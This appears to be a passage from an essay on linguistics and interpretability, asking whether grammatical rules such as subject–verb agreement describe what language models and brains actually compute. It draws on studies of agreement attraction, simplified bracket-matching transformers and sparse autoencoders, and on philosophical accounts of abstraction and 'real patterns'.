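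Language models' probabilities mix grammar with other influences in the same way. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) reports that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. It gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower, because the words are rarer.

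Grammars also leave out timing. Most readers stumble over the last word of "The horse raced past the barn fell", because by then they have taken "raced" as the main verb. They don't stumble over "The horse ridden past the barn fell". The two sentences have the same structure, so the difference must come from what readers have worked out at each moment.

It can be hard to tell which omitted detail is responsible for a phenomenon. Lyn Frazier (1985) discussed the sentence "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was well decorated", which many people accept although "the maid" has no verb. In 1999, Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported that English speakers rated sentences with this fault about as highly as complete ones, and they attributed the result to limits on memory. But German readers don't show the effect in German, and in 2016 Stefan Frank and colleagues reported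 that German and Dutch speakers do show it when they read English. Their memory limits are presumably the same in both languages. Frank and colleagues proposed that readers rely on patterns they learned from each language, and German and Dutch often put several verbs at the end of a sentence. If so, the effect depends on learning history at least as much as on memory.

### Agreement attraction

The best-studied errors involve attractors. A plural attractor can hide an agreement error from readers, whereas a singular one has little effect. In 2009, Matthew Wagers, Ellen Lau and Colin Phillips defended an explanation based on memory retrieval. On their account, the reader reaches the verb and searches memory for a noun with suitable features. A plural verb prompts a search for a plural subject, but a singular verb prompts a search for a subject of any number, because singular is the default.

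To see how this could produce the asymmetry, suppose that a noun scores 4 points for being the subject and, when the search is for a plural, 2 more for being plural. Memory is noisy, so let the chance of retrieving each noun be proportional to e raised to the power of its score. These numbers are invented, but they give the right pattern:

| What the reader sees | Score of the head | Score of the other noun | Chance of retrieving the other noun |
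|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets are | 4 | 2 | 12% |
| The key to the cabinets is | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| The keys to the cabinet is | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| The keys to the cabinet are | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |

In the top row, a reader who retrieves "cabinets" finds a plural noun to match "are" and misses the error. This happens over six times as often as the corresponding mistake in the third row. The grammar supplies the features "subject" and "plural", but not the scores and noise that the asymmetry depends on.

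GPT-2 has an asymmetry too. In the results that Futrell and Mahowald present for sentences like the running example, it always gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one after a plural subject, but did so only 79% of the time after a singular subject. (People choose the right verb about 85% of the time in such sentences.) We can also hold the verb constant and vary the subject. "Is" was always more probable after the singular subject than after the plural one, and "are" was more probable after the plural subject in 95% of cases. So the subject's number nearly always shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but after singular subjects something else sometimes outweighed it, perhaps the attractor or a general preference for certain verbs. A grammar describes the subject's influence but leaves out this other influence.

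### When a simplified network stops matching

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before studying it, assuming that the simplified network still works in essentially the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running the simplified networks and comparing their predictions with those of the originals.

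They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. One test used familiar patterns of opening and closing with different types of bracket, as when "[](){}" replaces "(){}[]". Another used new patterns, and a third used strings that could be nested more deeply than any in training. The networks were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

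The networks seemed to use an understandable procedure. The first layer worked out how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second used this depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention. An attention head computes two vectors at each position, a query and a key, and gives most weight to the earlier positions whose keys best match the current query. The researchers simplified this process in three ways:

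- They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most in 1,000 training strings, a method called singular value decomposition.
- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the weight to the single best match, which is known as one-hot attention.

With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. Simplifying the network by clustering had the same weakness. Anyone who studied either simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

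The errors help explain why. One of the main directions distinguished odd depths from even ones. When a network selected the wrong bracket, it tended to be two levels too deep or too shallow, and so had the same parity as the right one. A simplified version with eight directions reproduced these errors at ordinary depths, but at depths 11 and 12 it did poorly in cases where the original succeeded. The original must have been using finer distinctions that hardly mattered for the strings used to make the simplified version.

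One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction, matching the original closely except on the deeper strings, where it did slightly better. In some of these cases, the original gave the right bracket more weight than any other, but gave the remaining brackets so much weight in total that its prediction was wrong. One-hot attention idealises the network by treating a graded quantity as all or nothing, and this brought the network closer to the rule for matching brackets. A linguist who ignores speakers' slips when describing their competence makes a similar change. The idealised system follows the rule better than the real one, so it is a poor guide to when the real one will fail.

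Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer programs. They trained the networks on Java functions, and the simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. This difference was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the program than for spaces and Java's reserved words. Simplifying one attention head changed 25% of predictions for repeated names in Java and up to 39% in the other languages. This head seemed to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because real programs contain other clues to which bracket is needed.

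One likely reason for these gaps is that singular value decomposition keeps the directions with the most variation, which may not be those with the most effect. A direction that matters in one sentence out of a thousand contributes almost nothing to the total variation, but it might still be what allows a network to ignore an attractor. Friedman and colleagues note that more varied data could reduce some of the gaps, but a method of this kind may still discard an important feature if the network represents it only weakly. They compare the problem with early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments with those patterns could not have revealed what the cells do.

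### The part that sparse autoencoders do not reconstruct

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector as a sum of features, and the error that always remains shows what the sum leaves out. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

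The error in an autoencoder's reconstructions seems to be systematic. Wes Gurnee (2024) found that replacing activations in GPT-2 Small with their reconstructions changed the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much as replacing them with random vectors equally far from the originals. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark (2024) found that a linear map from the original activations could predict about half of the error, and that larger autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same passages of text poorly as smaller ones did. Adding features may therefore not be enough to recover what the reconstructions leave out.

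The most relevant study of agreement is by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024), who used sparse autoencoders to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Many of the features were easy to interpret, such as ones that respond to plural nouns. The circuits also included error terms, which are the parts of the activations that the features don't capture. When the researchers removed the errors from the main activation vectors, the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour much less well. A list of interpretable features can therefore look like a grammar while leaving out part of the computation.

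### Which details may be left out

Philosophers have proposed several tests for what an explanation may leave out. Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), starts with a full causal account that guarantees the event to be explained, then makes it less specific for as long as it still guarantees the event. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference to the event. If a cannonball breaks a window, we can replace its exact weight with a minimum weight, but we cannot leave out its weight altogether. For a model that produces "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", we might start with all 46,080 activations and end with a single condition, that the value along one direction exceeds some threshold.

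Without a further restriction, we could keep making an explanation more general until it was a list of every possible cause joined by "or". Strevens therefore requires the causal processes that fit an explanation to be similar to one another. This would exclude many of the artificial groupings discussed earlier, although we would have to judge which processes are similar.

James Woodward's test, conditional irrelevance, is closer to what experimenters can do with a network. Many low-level details affect the verb, because changing enough of them turns PLURAL into SINGULAR. They are conditionally irrelevant if changing them makes no further difference to the verb while the subject's number stays the same. Experimenters could test this by copying the supposed number state from "the keys", "the dogs" and "the parents" into the same sentence. If the probability of "are" depends on which plural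 noun the state came from, "plural" leaves out something relevant to that probability. "Plural" may still be enough to predict which verb is more likely.

Conditional irrelevance can also hold in one range of cases and fail in another. In the bracket networks, for strings no deeper than those used in training, the best match predicted the answer well and the weight on other positions hardly mattered. In deeper strings, that weight did matter. Anyone who claims that a detail is irrelevant should therefore state the conditions under which this has been checked.

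Arnon Levy and William Bechtel (2013) defend explanations that leave out almost everything about the parts of a mechanism but keep its organisation. They discuss a pattern of connections that biologists have found in many systems of genes. Gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z becomes active only when X and Y are both on:

```
X ──▶ Y ──▶ Z
└───────────▲      Z needs both X and Y
```

Y takes time to build up. If X comes on only briefly, it goes off before Y is ready, and Z never responds. The arrangement filters out short signals whatever the genes are made of. But the explanation depends on Y being slow, so in this case timing is part of the organisation.

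For the same reason, we cannot judge a grammatical state without knowing its connections. A description that keeps only the subject's number and the verb leaves out the organisation that distinguishes the two small grammars.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011) have the strictest requirement. For a model to explain something in neuroscience, its variables must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations. Their main example of a model that fails is an equation for the movement of two index fingers:

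```
rate of change of φ  =  −a sin φ  −  2b sin 2φ
```

Here φ is the phase difference between the fingers, which is 0 when they move together and half a cycle when they alternate. Alternation is stable only if b/a is more than 1/4. This ratio falls as people move faster, and the equation correctly predicts a sudden switch from alternating to moving together. Kaplan and Craver argue that the equation describes this switch without explaining it, because a and b do not stand for anything known in the nervous system.

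By this standard, the rule that a verb agrees with its subject explains why somebody says "are" only if the speaker has a state that represents the subject's number and a causal route from that state to the verb. Causal abstraction was designed to establish such correspondences between rules and states in networks. The correspondence can be partial, because Kaplan and Craver accept models that leave out detail. Their critics reply that some mathematical models explain why very different mechanisms behave alike, and that mapping each variable onto a part of one mechanism would not explain this similarity.

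Under each of the tests, whether we can omit a detail depends on what we want to explain. For example, the strength of an attractor greatly affects how often people choose the wrong verb, even though it doesn't affect which verb is grammatical.

### Building upwards from neurons

One could avoid omitting the wrong details by starting with the neurons. In *Neurobiological Causal Models of Language Processing*, Fitz, Hagoort and Petersson propose building models of language from well-established facts about the nervous system. The neurons in these models send brief electrical pulses, respond over measurable periods of time and form connections that either excite or inhibit other neurons. In the usual artificial networks, a connection can switch between exciting and inhibiting during training, which does not happen in the brain.

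They mainly argue that many different algorithms can fit any finite set of observations, so even a model that matched everything people do with language might use the wrong one. They compare such a model to a statistical model that forecasts the weather accurately but is not a model of the atmosphere. Choosing between algorithms requires evidence about the brain itself. In their view, we may ignore a lower level only after showing how the higher level reduces to it, and until then an abstraction is likely to be spurious.

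One detail that could matter is that a neuron becomes harder or easier to excite after it fires, sometimes for several seconds. In simulations, networks of such neurons could use these changes to hold information about a sentence, and the span of the memory was proportional to how long the changes lasted. The networks also reached different states for two occurrences of "boy" in the same sentence, which helped to keep track of who did what. Researchers could not have found this possible form of memory with a model that left out these changes.

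Fitz and colleagues also question whether the brain needs to build trees. A computer can work out (2 + 3) × 4 by computing 5 and then 20, without storing a diagram of the expression. Similarly, a brain could combine "the" with "cat", combine the result with what follows, and finish in a state that represents the meaning. The tree would then describe the order of the operations, and a search for a tree-shaped object in the brain would fail even though the grammar described the structure correctly.

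Nested sentences require a memory for unfinished business. Fitz and colleagues point out that one continuous quantity, such as a neuron's voltage, could in principle serve as a stack, with each new item pushing the earlier ones further along its decimal expansion. Take "The keys that the man that the dogs follow wants are on the table", and let 1 stand for singular and 2 for plural:

```
keys:   (2 + 0)    / 10  =  0.2
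man:    (1 + 0.2)  / 10  =  0.12
dogs:   (2 + 0.12) / 10  =  0.212
```

To retrieve an item, we multiply by ten and take the whole number. This gives 2 for "follow", leaving 0.12, then 1 for "wants", leaving 0.2, and then 2 for "are". With perfect precision, we could store any number of nouns. But if noise changes 0.212 to 0.214, we retrieve 2, 1 and 4, and can no longer tell whether "keys" was singular or plural, because each retrieval multiplies the error by ten. Fitz and colleagues note that this sort of noise reduces such a system to a finite-state machine. If a brain stored agreement like this, a grammar with unlimited nesting would be an idealisation that assumes noiseless neurons.

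The proposal is valuable because it lets researchers test the omitted details by adding or removing a property of the neurons and seeing whether the network can still do the task. But requiring a reduction before anyone relies on an abstraction seems too strict. Biologists used Mendel's laws of inheritance successfully for decades before they knew the structure of DNA, and linguists can test whether a detail matters without a full account of the neurons. One way to find out whether the simulated networks can do a language task is also to train simple classifiers to read linguistic categories off their activity, and these classifiers have the same weakness as probes.

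Fitz and colleagues want to keep abstract descriptions. Their long-term aim is to use the neurobiology to derive a cognitive model with the same structure, which amounts to finding a state map. They warn that linguists may have to revise any linguistic categories that turn out to have no neurobiological counterpart.

### Whether the remaining grammar is true

A grammar could describe something real even if it had no neat counterpart in the mechanism. Daniel Dennett makes this argument about beliefs. Suppose aliens could predict a person's movements perfectly from the physics of atoms. If they didn't know that the person wanted coffee, they would miss what this trip to the coffee shop had in common with others. Dennett says that the accuracy of their theory comes with "cumbersomeness, lack of generality, and unwanted detail". In his sense, a pattern is real if it allows a more compact description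 that is useful for prediction, even if the description has exceptions.

Suppose we want to record whether each of 1,000 verbs is singular or plural, and half are singular. Listing the forms one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the rule that a verb agrees with the head noun is right 980 times, we need only the rule and about 140 bits to identify the 20 exceptions. The rule captures most of the information about the verbs' forms, even though it is false as a universal statement about them.

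Futrell and Mahowald apply Dennett's idea to grammar. They expect the processes behind agreement in a language model to be messy and to match categories such as "grammatical subject" only roughly. They think it would be wrong to conclude that there are no subjects, because an account of agreement in terms of activations alone would be hopelessly complicated. They treat competence the same way, as a construct justified by its role in explaining performance, in both people and networks.

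This defence, based on compression, can show that a grammar is a good summary, but not that a particular network is organised that way. Agreement with the latest noun is also a real pattern. If it is right for 940 of the 1,000 verbs, we need about 320 bits for the exceptions, which is worse than 140 but much better than 1,000. Given only a record of sentences, we would choose between the two small grammars by which takes fewer symbols to write down.

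Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman raise a different difficulty in *The language of real patterns*, a commentary on the article. A standard example of real patterns is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Shapes called gliders emerge and travel across the grid, and one can predict their movement without thinking about cells. According to Futrell and Mahowald, who replied to the commentaries in 2026, Nefdt and Ladyman object that the Game of Life produces complicated patterns from a simple mechanism, whereas the account of language puts a simple theory on top of a complicated mechanism. Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head.

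Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison, because nobody supposes that the mechanism beneath them is simple. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without having thought about it, so there need not be a separate brain state for each belief. This comparison deals with the order of simplicity but is less helpful on the question of location. If a grammar can be real without matching any single mechanism, we can't infer from its reality that a given brain or network realises it.

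Nefdt and Ladyman connect real patterns with what philosophers call modal structure, meaning what could, must or would happen in different circumstances. In a related paper, *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, they accept that language models are good scientific models of certain aspects of language, in so far as they capture its modal structure. This is a stricter standard than compression, because a summary of past sentences may be short and accurate without showing what would happen if "keys" became "key". A rule that the verb agrees with the head noun and a rule that it agrees with the latest noun give different predictions for that change, and we can check which is right.

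Millière, in another commentary, also finds "real pattern" too permissive, since many statistical regularities would qualify. He argues that language models implement particular algorithms, and that researchers can identify these with interchange interventions, provided they use simple mappings and test their predictions on new cases. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for these methods but expect less tidy answers. They point out that if linguistic competence required a circuit that computed a function exactly, human brains would lack it too.

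Much of this disagreement is about how good a match must be, and the uneven transfer between filler–gap constructions is a reason for caution. Treating grammars as hypotheses about algorithms, as Millière does, is also a problem, because many algorithms can use the structures that a single grammar permits. An intervention can therefore rule out one algorithm without ruling out the grammar.

Nastase and colleagues (*Neuron*, October 2026) expect little from refining existing grammars. They argue that language models and brains both encode language as patterns of activity across many units, without separate compartments for syntax and meaning. They think explaining how language arises from such a code will take new kinds of theory. They distinguish a rule, which is a compact symbolic statement that extends beyond experience, from a convention, which is a complex regularity learned from experience.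 On this view, someone who says "the keys to the cabinet were missing" is following a learned convention rather than consulting a rule.

Part of their evidence comes from brain recordings made during about 100 hours of natural conversation. Vectors from a speech recognition model predicted the activity at many electrodes far better than phonemes and parts of speech did. But these vectors carry much more information than a short list of categories, including information about meaning and context, so we would expect them to predict better even if the brain also used those categories. Nastase and colleagues accept that such a match does not show that the brain uses the same algorithm. Fitz and colleagues go further, calling the fit between language models and brain data merely correlational.

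Nastase and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn that a linguistic category we can decode from a model may not drive its computations. They add that attention heads that seem to pick out direct objects are also sensitive to whether the object makes sense. This sensitivity counts against a purely syntactic mechanism, but syntactic structure could still be one of several influences. The successful edits to single bindings in GPT-OSS, described earlier, are evidence that some of this structure affects the model's computations.

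The bracket networks show how hard it can be to separate rules from conventions. They were almost perfect on patterns they had never seen, as we would expect if they had learned a rule. At new depths they were right about three quarters of the time, which is too often for memorised patterns but not often enough for the full rule. Whether we describe the networks by a rule or by a convention, we would have to add where they become unreliable. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, Nastase and colleagues describe the convention as making the verb agree in number with the matching subject. They reject the rule as an account of the mechanism, but they still need the grammar's terms to say what the speaker has learned.
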